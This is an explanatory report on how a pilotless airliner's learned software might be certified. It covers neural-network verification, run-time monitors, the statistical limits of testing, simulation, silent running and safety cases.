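Formal verification proves mathematically that software has a property for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers replace some tests with proofs, and Airbus has used formal verification on conventional flight software. For neural networks, the standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for large unmanned aircraft.

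ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side) by looking up the situation in a table of more than two gigabytes. The table was too big for many aircraft computers, so researchers at Stanford trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it using about three megabytes in total. Each network had 300 units, and each unit outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, so a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units.

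Within any one pattern, however, the network is a plain linear formula, which is easy to analyse. A verifier exploits this by ruling out many patterns at once. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two units:

*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)  *b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5)  output = *a* − 2*b*

Suppose the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 0.5. Bounding each unit separately puts *a* between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, so the output could be anywhere from −1 to 1, which is too wide a range to prove the property. The verifier then splits the input range at *x* = 0.5. Below that point both units are zero, and above it the output is (2*x* − 1) − (2*x* − 1). The output is therefore zero in both halves, which proves the property. For larger networks, the challenge is to complete the proof with few splits.

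In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a method of this family, called Reluplex, on the ACAS Xu networks. They proved, for example, that certain networks never advise "no turn" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input for which one network violated a property it should have had. Some proofs took many hours. The best tools now settle most of the same questions in seconds or minutes and can check some image-recognition networks with far more weights, though only against tiny changes to the image.

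The proofs covered single pieces of advice, but a collision-avoidance system has to prevent collisions throughout an encounter. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters in 2022. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and another aircraft that flew straight, they found cases in which the early prototype's networks led to a collision. As with any other requirement, proving that a component has a property for every possible input does not show that it was the right property to prove.

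The network that processes runway camera images is harder to verify. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "another aircraft straight ahead" as a range of numbers, but no such range describes "a picture of a runway". A verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of one photograph. This is useful evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show that the network finds every runway, a property nobody can state in pixels. For learned components that handle images or speech, formal verification will therefore supplement testing rather than replace it. It is better suited to networks that work with physical quantities, and authorities should probably insist on it there.

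### Watching the network in flight

If nobody can assure the network to level A, an applicant can try to make its errors harmless. A run-time monitor, assured by conventional means, checks each output, and a simpler backup takes over when the output looks unsafe. ARP4754 already allows something similar for ordinary software. If two independent parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, one can be at level A and the other as low as level C, which is within the range ED-324 is meant to cover. The applicant would have to persuade EASA that an independent monitor is more than the "part of a larger system" for which the agency refuses to lower the level.

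Monitors work well when a safe response is simple. On the F-16 fighter, a system compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved about a dozen pilots. The monitor does not have to determine why the aircraft was diving or what the pilot intended, because climbing is nearly always safe.

For an airliner on approach, the equivalent is to abandon the landing and climb. Suppose the runway network is dangerously wrong on one landing in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of those errors. The monitor also raises a false alarm on one landing in 1,000. If *p*, *m* and *a* are those three rates and *f* is the chance that the backup response ends in a crash, the risk per landing is roughly

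*p* × *m* + (*p* + *a*) × *f*

The limit of one in a billion per hour allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing on a flight of two and a half hours. These rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Risk per landing | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10⁻⁴ | 40,000 times too high |
| Monitor, backup fails one time in a million | About 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Within it |
| Monitor, backup fails one time in 1,000 | About 10⁻⁶ | About 440 times too high |
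| Monitor, no safe backup at all | About 10⁻³ | About 440,000 times too high |

The last arrangement is worse than having no monitor. Ten of every 11 alarms are false, so an aircraft with no safe alternative usually gives up a good landing when it acts on one. At these rates, acting on the alarm reduces the risk only if the backup fails less than about 9% of the time, and meeting the limit requires a backup that almost never fails. Most uses of the backup follow false alarms, so an applicant would gain more from reducing false alarms than from improving the network.

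Whether the aircraft has a safe backup changes during the flight. In cruise it can hold its height and heading for a while, and after touchdown it can brake in a straight line. On an approach it can usually climb away, but it still has to land somewhere, and each attempt uses fuel. A dirty lens that triggered an alarm on the first approach will trigger it again on the next. If satellite signals are jammed, fuel is low and only the camera can show where the runway is, the aircraft has no safe alternative to relying on the network. Requiring an airport with radio beams within reach would prevent this, but it would also remove part of the reason for having the camera.

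Even when a backup exists, monitors face the related objection that a monitor able to locate the runway exactly could replace the network. In practice, a monitor can use a rougher check, such as whether the runway's reported position has jumped further in one second than the aircraft could have moved. Such checks catch sudden errors but are poor at catching a network that has steadily tracked the wrong runway, or a taxiway, since the approach began.

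Decisions are the hardest to monitor. Simple code can reject an airport that is out of range, closed by an obstruction or too short for the aircraft's weight, and fall back on the nearest one that passes those checks. But the code cannot detect that the system has misread a description of smoke, or that it has chosen, from two airports that both pass, the one without the hospital a passenger needs. In such cases there is no safe state to fall back to, only another decision, so the applicant has to show that the network itself decides well enough, for now mainly by testing it.

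## How much testing would be enough

The simplest test of an autonomous system would be to fly it for a long time and count the failures. The flight time needed can be calculated with basic probability theory.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it gets through *n* hours without failing is then e^(−λ*n*). A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λ*n*) equal to 0.05 gives λ*n* ≈ 3, and so

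λ ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* hours of testing without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per hour. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a claim of at most about one failure in 333 hours.

The rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the tests contain the same mix of conditions as airline service, and that someone notices every failure. It also applies only to the version tested. A software update may introduce a new fault, so strictly the count restarts from zero after each update. A failure during the test increases the amount of testing required. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two, about 6.3.

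The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion per hour, so *n* must be 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, accumulates 3.65 million hours a year and would need about 820 years. All the world's airlines together operate some 39 million flights a year, averaging about two and a half hours each, and would need about 31 years.

It would take less testing to show that an autonomous system matches the accident rate of today's crews. IATA (2026) put the average for 2021 to 2025 at one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, a steadier figure than any single year's. Showing at 95% confidence that a new system is no worse would take about 16.8 million flights without a fatal accident. The same 1,000 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would need about nine years to fly that many.

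Nine years is a plausible length for an airliner programme, but the aircraft would have to make those flights before anybody knew whether the aircraft were safe. The test would also reject many good systems. A system exactly as safe as today's crews would have only a 5% chance of completing 16.8 million flights without a fatal accident. It would have to be more than four times as safe to have an even chance, and about 13 times as safe to have an 80% chance.

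### The case against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met limits like these. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, of a NASA research centre, considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the certification limit. One copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

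They also examined reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's failures so far and predict how reliable it will be once programmers have fixed more bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. Extending the curve suggested that the program would meet the limit after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

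Running several different programs and taking a vote does not solve the problem, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

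Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe. For an assessor who starts with no opinion, a clean run of any length gives only a 50:50 chance of another clean run as long. The odds are better for an assessor who already has grounds for confidence. In the simplest version of their formula, that confidence counts as clean hours already flown. If it is equivalent to a million hours, 1,000 clean hours of testing raise the total to 1,001,000, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from before the test.

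A good development record is one possible but weak source of that confidence. If a manufacturer's method has produced an adequate system in all *n* earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next system is adequate is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still one chance in 12 that the next system falls short.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some complex software had proved extremely reliable, but people knew this only after long use. Even long use may not be enough. The Airbus A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours when Qantas Flight 72 exposed the flaw in their computers. If that flight had gone normally, the record would have supported a claim of only about one such failure in nine million hours.

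Part of the 1993 argument is out of date, because running many copies of a program in simulation now costs very little. Butler and Finelli also noted an exception that matters more for autonomous flight than for the systems they had in mind. The time a test takes depends on how often the system has to act. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, but a system might have to choose a diversion airport only once in thousands of hours. If it is allowed to get one such decision in a million wrong, three million test cases without an error would be enough, and one computer could run them in five weeks at a second each. Checking the answers would be harder. If an experienced captain needed ten minutes to judge each one, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years.

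### Counting what engineers already know

Nobody would certify an aircraft on test hours alone. The applicant would also have design reviews, proofs and experience with similar systems, and Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities using the results. But few engineers could honestly say how much more likely a rate of one in ten billion is than one in a hundred billion.

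Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. The method grew out of *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which examined what to conclude from an expert's uncertain claim.

Suppose that before testing an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in ten billion hours, and has no view about the other 10%. The worst case that fits this belief puts the 90% at exactly one in ten billion and the 10% just above the limit of one in a billion, where a clean test is least likely to expose it. After *n* clean hours, the odds that the system meets the limit are

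9 × e^(0.9*n*/10⁹) to 1

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 830 million hours of testing. That is less than a third of the 3 billion needed without the prior belief, but 1,000 aircraft would still need some 230 years. If the assessor started at 94% confidence, the same fleet would need about 60 years, but nearly all of the final 95% would rest on the assessor's opinion.

Under this method, testing does not help an assessor who is 90% confident that the system meets the limit but has no confidence that it is any better. This is because a system just inside the limit and one just outside it produce almost identical records. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped the assumption that tests are independent and found that good results can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence unless it is high enough at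 the start. This happens because a very long run without failures can be a sign that the tests are near copies of one another.

The method prevents an assessor from concluding more than a stated belief supports, but it does not test whether the belief is sound. For conventional flight software, decades of experience with similar systems provide some basis for a figure such as 90%. No comparable history exists for a trained network that decides where to divert, so the figure would be little more than a guess.

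### Arguing from the design

Another reply to the 1993 papers looks for a design that needs less testing. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed one with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. Channel A does the full job and is reliable enough to test. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no flaws at all. The chance that the system fails is then at most

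(chance that A fails) × (chance that B contains any flaw)

Engineers can multiply these two numbers, unlike the failure rates of two ordinary programs. A flawless program never fails on any input, so the chance that B is flawless does not depend on how difficult the input is. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls this calculation "pure arithmetic". *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, extended the idea to systems that must respond in real time.

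If A fails once in 100,000 hours and B has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw, multiplying the two gives one in a billion per hour. Demonstrating A's failure rate takes 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft could fly in 300 days at 10 hours a day each.

The weak point is channel B's figure. To justify it from the record of similar programs, an assessor would need about 10,000 earlier ones, all flawless. In practice, the figure would have to rest on proof and on the channel's simplicity, and a proof cannot show that the requirement was right. Channel B also needs a simple safe response, as a run-time monitor does, and a choice between two diversion airports does not offer one.

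### A precedent: landing in fog

Authorities already accept claims of one-in-a-million risks for systems that land airliners when the pilots can barely see the runway, although nobody flies a million test landings. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets the acceptable chance per landing of each kind of bad touchdown.

| Event | Conditions varying as in service | One condition at its worst |
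|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the structure above its limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

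The manufacturer simulates many landings under randomly chosen conditions, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The conditions include the aircraft's weight, balance and flap setting, the wind, errors in the airport's radio beams, and tolerances in the aircraft's equipment. Aviation authorities publish wind models for these simulations.

#### Bounding the scatter

Neither EASA nor the FAA specifies how many simulated landings an automatic system must complete. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing that the chance of a miss is at most one in a million would take three million simulated landings without a miss. According to *Flight Technical Error Evaluations for GBAS* (2018), engineers usually fit a bell curve to the simulated touchdown points instead and estimate the chance of a miss from its tails.

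EASA's guidance includes a hypothetical aeroplane that touches down on average 457 m along the runway, with a standard deviation of 67 m. The near limit of 60 m is 5.9 standard deviations from the average, and the far limit of 823 m is 5.5. If touchdowns follow a bell curve, the aircraft would land short about twice in a billion landings and long about 25 times in a billion, both well within the limit of one in a million. If the standard deviation were 90 m, it would land long about 24 times in a million and fail. These results depend on real touchdowns following the bell curve far from the average, where there are few landings to check it against.

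#### Checking the simulator

Manufacturers typically also fly about 100 real landings to validate the simulator. By themselves, 100 landings without a miss support only a claim that the system misses no more than about one landing in 33. Under the FAA's *AC 20-191*, a circular on low-visibility landing, engineers can compare flight recordings moment by moment with the simulator's output.

Test crews try to land in the strongest steady winds for which the manufacturer wants approval. If they don't encounter winds that strong, EASA may accept four landings in at least 80% of that wind, provided that the simulator matches the flights and the system has spare margin. EASA also limits how far simulation can extend the flight test results. Landings at an airport 5,000 feet above sea level can support approval up to 8,000 feet with the help of simulation, but EASA gives no credit for simulation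 at 11,000 feet or more.

EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* (2022) also uses both flight and simulation for the period after touchdown. The manufacturer must show, mainly in flight and with 90% confidence, that the chance of the aircraft straying more than 8.2 m from the centreline is below 5%. About 45 landings, all within that limit, would be enough. For systems that must keep steering after a failure, the chance that the outer landing gear strays more than 21 m from the centreline at speed must be below one in a million, which the manufacturer shows by simulation.

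When a pilot lands by hand using guidance on a head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's line of sight, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated and 100 real test landings. It expects pilots of varied experience to fly them, because differences between pilots are then a source of variation.

#### Why it works

Automatic landing is a short task, and its success can be measured as a distance. Engineers have studied the main disturbances for decades and can describe them with standard models. A slightly stronger wind usually moves the touchdown point slightly, so results at two wind speeds help predict those in between. The authorities also lowered the weather limits gradually. The FAA's *AC-20-57* (1968) treated experience with automatic landing in normal operations as essential before further reductions. Pilots can also intervene, since the manufacturer must show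 that they can disconnect a failed system and either land or climb away.

Few of the crew's other tasks have these advantages. The closest are probably steering on the take-off run and flying with an engine out, where engineers can again measure the aircraft's path. There is no standard model of what can go wrong in a cabin, and a small change in what a flight attendant says may completely change the right decision.

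### Simulating a whole flight

If a simulator ran 1,000 times faster than real time on 10,000 processors, it would complete 3 billion flight hours in less than two weeks. More simulated hours reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they do not correct errors in the simulator. If its designers did not know that a leaking galley pipe can short-circuit a particular computer, that failure will not occur in any of the 3 billion hours.

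Methods for judging a simulator's credibility exist mainly for physical behaviour. EASA's proposed memorandum *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) concerns the strength of aircraft structures, and the *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) cover how helicopters fly. The rotorcraft guidelines base the assessment of a simulation on how much a certification decision would depend on it, how far it goes beyond what flight tests have covered, and how credible it is. The same criteria suit an autonomous airliner but would raise more concern, because the whole decision could depend on the simulation and the most important cases would be those that no flight test had covered.

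People are the hardest part to simulate. Engineers can compare a simulated gust with a measured one, but a controller may answer the same call in many ways. An applicant could record thousands of real exchanges and check that the simulated controller gives each kind of reply, including mishearings, as often as real controllers do. Language models can already produce convincing radio conversations, which makes such a simulator easier to build, but the applicant would still need the recordings to check that the mix of conversations is realistic.

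### Sampling rare events on purpose

Most simulated hours are uneventful, so testers can save effort by simulating dangerous events more often than they really occur and then correcting for it, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose that satellite signals turn false on one approach in 100,000, and that the system mishandles one such case in 1,000. Random simulation would produce, on average, one failure in every 100 million approaches. If every simulated approach includes a false signal, 10,000 approaches will produce about ten failures. The tester then multiplies this failure rate of one in 1,000 by the one-in-100,000 chance of a false signal and gets the same one in 100 million from far fewer simulated approaches.

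The correction depends on knowing how common the event is. If false signals really occur on one approach in 1,000, the true risk is 100 times the estimate. This is a practical concern because IATA reported that incidents of false satellite signals rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that methods of this kind typically need detailed data or validated models. The technique measures known dangers efficiently, but it cannot measure unknown ones because an event that nobody has listed never enters the sample.

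### Replaying recorded incidents

Recorded incidents let an applicant test the system on events that actually happened. For example, the applicant can feed it the data from Qantas Flight 32 and see how it interprets the stream of fault messages. The recording is valid only until the system acts differently from the crew. If the crew kept circling when the system would have landed at once, the recording has no data for that earlier landing, and a simulator has to supply it.

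Famous accidents also make poor tests, because the designers have read the reports and may have trained the system on them. An authority could instead hold back a set of lesser-known incidents, which airlines and investigators already have in large numbers, and change the details of each one. But handling 300 incidents without a mistake would only support a claim of at most about one mistake per 100 incidents, so replaying incidents is better for finding flaws than for estimating how often they occur.

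### Running silently beside the crew

In silent running, the system operates on ordinary airline flights, receives the same data as the crew's instruments and records what it would have done, but controls nothing. It encounters real conditions in their real proportions, including those nobody thought to simulate, and adds almost no risk for passengers. If the system had no failures, a year of silent running on 1,000 aircraft would provide enough hours to support a claim of one failure in 1.2 million hours. About 365,000 of those flights would involve a malfunction, if malfunctions still occur on 20% of flights, the share that cockpit observers recorded.

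The method works well for perception. If a camera network places the runway 30 m to the left of where the aircraft then lands, engineers know it was wrong. They can check whether the system understood a controller's instruction in the same way, by comparing its interpretation with the pilots' readback.

Decisions are harder to judge, because the crew acts and the system does not. Salako and Muhammad discuss a similar difficulty with a safety monitor in a driverless car. If the car brakes and no crash follows, that does not prove braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model. On an airliner, the crew might smell burning and divert when the system would have continued. If mechanics find a failed oven fan, continuing would probably have been safe, but if they find nothing, nobody can tell whether the crew or the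 system was right.

Reviewing disagreements between the system and the crew is at least feasible. If they disagreed on one flight in 100, the fleet would produce about 18,000 cases a year. At an hour each, reviewing them would take about nine captains working full time. The captains should not assume that the crew was right, and should also review a sample of the flights where the two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

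The records must show what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that even a cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic claims when a log records failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. For an airliner, the equivalents are an unnecessary diversion and a missed fire, and a log that counted both as "wrong decision" would be of little use.

Silent running cannot show how the system copes with the results of its own decisions. The crew keeps flying the aircraft, so the system always starts from a position that competent pilots have arranged. Suppose it would have begun its descent ten minutes late. If it had been in control, it would have arrived near the airport too high and too fast, and would have had to correct this in busy airspace. In silent running, the pilots descend on time and the log records one brief disagreement. The system's radio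 calls also go unanswered, because the controller is talking to the pilots. Engineers can continue the flight in a simulator from the point of disagreement, but that evidence is only as credible as the simulator.

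## Building the safety case and judging it

Task lists, fault trees, software records and test results each support part of the claim that a pilotless airliner is safe. The applicant still has to explain how they support the whole claim together, and the authority has to decide whether they do. The nuclear, rail and defence industries use a safety case for this. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

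### Claims, reasoning and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into sub-claims until each is small enough for a test, an analysis or a record to support. The reasoning that connects the claims matters as much as the evidence. Suppose an applicant claims that a pilotless airliner will land in time whenever a fire starts on board, and offers three sub-claims: the cabin crew's report reaches the system, the system chooses a runway within reach, and the aircraft can still land after cutting power to the burning equipment. Even if tests supported all three, the top claim could be false, because a fire may start where nobody can smell it. A reviewer could spot that gap in a one-page argument but would probably miss it in three separate test reports.

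Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed. A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" describes how the goals below it support that claim, and a "solution" is a piece of evidence (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. A small black square marks where readers need a separate argument for trusting something, such as the list of hazards.

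Authorities certify airliners rule by rule. An applicant whose aircraft meets every paragraph of its certification basis doesn't also have to argue that it is safe, because authorities have revised the paragraphs after decades of accidents. This works well for an airliner that resembles earlier ones. But the rules leave judgement to the crew, so an applicant could comply with every paragraph that still applied without showing that an autonomous system makes good decisions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a trend in new technology towards setting high-level objectives and leaving developers to argue that they have met them.

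If a safety case is used alone, the applicant chooses the claims and could leave out something that a rule would have required it to address, such as a catastrophic single failure. An authority would do best to keep every rule that makes sense without a pilot and also require a safety case, probably through a special condition. Much of the evidence can serve both. For example, *DesCert* (2022) aligns its claims about a software component with DO-178C's objectives.

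### A skeleton for a pilotless airliner

The top claim has to name the operation and the safety level. A hypothetical one might read:

> This 180-seat jet can carry passengers between 20 listed airports, within its stated operational domain, with no pilot aboard and one ground supervisor for every five flights. Its expected rate of fatal accidents is at most four per 100 million flight hours. Every failure condition meets its existing limit. For each class of event on a list fixed in advance, the system performs within an agreed margin of ordinary qualified crews.

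This claim combines the three interpretations of equivalence to two pilots and sets the accident rate at half the estimate for two-pilot flights. Five sub-claims could support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest link | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task list covers everything the crew does for safety | Appendix D, cockpit observations, incident reports | Rescues that left no record | A useful crew action that matches no listed task |
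| Failures stay within their limits with no pilot to help | Fault trees, common-cause analyses, ground-rig tests | Independence of the main system and its backup | One fault, update or attack that disables both |
| The software meets its requirements, and monitors contain errors in its learned parts | DO-178C records, learning assurance, proofs, monitor tests | No accepted method for learned software at level A | A dangerous output that the monitor accepts |
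| The system flies and decides well enough | Simulation, replayed incidents, silent running, flight test | Realism of the simulator, and the scoring of decisions | A common event in service that the simulator never produces |
| The airline keeps to the conditions that the case assumes | Supervisor trials, maintenance and data-link records | Procedures that people gradually stop following | Supervisors who routinely watch more flights than in the trials |

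The applicant must also argue that every way of losing the aircraft falls under at least one of the five. Nobody can prove this, but an authority can test it, for example by checking where each of 200 past accidents would fall, including some the applicant had not studied. An accident that fitted none of the five would invalidate the argument, even if all the evidence was sound.

Hawkins and colleagues split the top-level argument differently, into one claim about operation inside the stated context and another about operation outside it. For an airliner, each row of the table then needs two answers, one for the domain in which the aircraft may depart and one for the wider domain in which it can still land.

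Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazard by combining a situation, the relevant state of the environment and a decision by the system. An example is "Approach to a listed airport, with standing water on the runway, and the system continues to land", which is a hazard even though every component may be working.

### What the published methods supply

Most methods for writing such a case come from outside airliner certification.

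UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement, covers self-driving vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and gives developers long lists of prompts, or topics the case should address. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contains prompts for light road vehicles and makes no specific attempt to cover other uses. The third edition added trucks in 2023. UL's *Intent and key principles* also lists lightweight unmanned aircraft within the standard's scope, but an airliner applicant would have to write most of the prompts itself. Even for cars, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

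York's two guides provide more of the argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems) covers one learned component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in eight stages, from defining the operating context to verification. Each stage ends with a pattern, which is part of a GSN argument with blanks for the developer to fill in.

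The guides leave gaps for a pilotless airliner. SACE assumes somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it covers only activities before the system enters service. AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before use, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models. They cite uses in a sepsis treatment adviser, a car's emergency braking system and, in aerospace, a wildfire alert system, but none that involves controlling an aircraft. They also see no settled way to define precise metrics for a learned component's safety requirements or to justify the choice of data.

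The Overarching Properties address a narrower problem, how to approve a product that the usual standards do not fit. A working group that began with an FAA workshop reduced the aims of existing standards to three properties, which Daw and Holloway restate in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025):

- Intent means that the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete.
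- Correctness means that the product does what the description requires in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the description has no unacceptable effect.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate and point to case studies. In one, engineers examined a neural network that monitored a backup battery. They could show innocuity but not fully show intent or correctness, because their data were not representative enough. Finding that gap was useful, but the critics are right that the properties are not enough on their own for approval. The working group tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties, but gave up after case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies. Wasson, of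 the air taxi maker Joby Aviation, and Holloway, of NASA, later wrote a guide to building and assessing the arguments, *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (2022). Assessors would still have to judge each argument on its merits, and the FAA does not appear to have accepted the properties as a general means of compliance.

*Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) focuses on the quality of a safety case's reasoning. It limits the case to five kinds of argument step, each with conditions attached. Sub-claims should imply the claim above them wherever possible. Whoever writes the case must also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A defeater may show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence does not support it. A truck that the runway camera missed would be the first kind. Discovering that the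 test images came from the airports used in training would be the second, since the camera might still work.

### A published argument for steering without a pilot

No one appears to have published a complete safety case for a pilotless airliner. Of the public work from 2025 and 2026, the closest to an airliner's needs is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA-sponsored study of a hypothetical level A system by Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them from GE. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses a safety case for software that decides whether a small drone may fly, given its mission, the weather and the operator's qualifications.

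The system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras feed three perception units. In each unit, a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system combines the three results and the autopilot steers. Paul and colleagues considered two versions, one with a human who can override the autopilot and one without, and treated failure as catastrophic in both.

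They then wrote an argument for each of the three properties. Innocuity was the hardest, because nobody can point to the part of a network that performs an unwanted function. They therefore listed every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, including by giving a wrong answer to an ordinary image it had not seen before. Each entry needs a safeguard, either in the component's requirements or in the equipment that receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

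The lack of a pilot matters most for that safeguard. A pilot who hears an announcement can take the controls, but without a pilot, the designers must also specify what steers the aircraft next. The safeguard would not catch an error if all three units gave the same wrong answer, which is quite possible if they run identical networks. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete.

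The data are also limited, which is reasonable for a study of how to make a safety argument. The images show one runway in a simulator from a camera on the right wing of a small Cessna, whereas the proposed design also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The 26,396 test images, taken once a second, cover about seven hours. The network's squared error was four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions. The example requirements require the network to compute the angle but set no limit on its error, and they omit the sideways distance. An assessor using these properties would probably catch both omissions when checking the intent property.

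### When a case is written to persuade

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence research company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

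The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40% of the risks were never properly closed, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel pipes ran close to hot ones. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed.

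Haddon-Cave's objection applies to safety cases in general. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave warned that GSN can make this worse because the diagram starts from the conclusion. Some of the diagrams he had seen were yards long. An applicant for a pilotless airliner would have billions of dollars at stake and a far larger safety case than the Nimrod's.

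He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, no longer outsourcing them, and giving operators and maintainers a major role. Most of this would suit airliners, whose safety cases should draw on airline pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and controllers. His proposal that the regulator or the armed services write the case would not transfer well to civil aviation, because an authority that wrote a case would have to judge its own work.

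A stronger protection is a second team whose job is to defeat the case, though reducing that team's record to a score can mislead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such score, which counts how many known defeaters the case's author has resolved. A similar count of risks would have given the Nimrod case about 60 out of 100, without showing that one of the other 40 would destroy an aircraft.

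### How sure an assessor can be

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims for the pilotless airliner. If the doubts are unrelated, the assessor should be only about 77% confident that all five hold. If the assessor doesn't know how the doubts are related, that confidence could be as low as 75%. Guaranteeing at least 95% overall would take 99% confidence in each.

Small doubts can also outweigh the accident rate in the top claim. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the rate is four per 100 million hours. If the argument is wrong, the assessor thinks the rate could be one per 100,000 hours, or 1,000 per 100 million. The average is then

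0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 14 fatal accidents per 100 million hours

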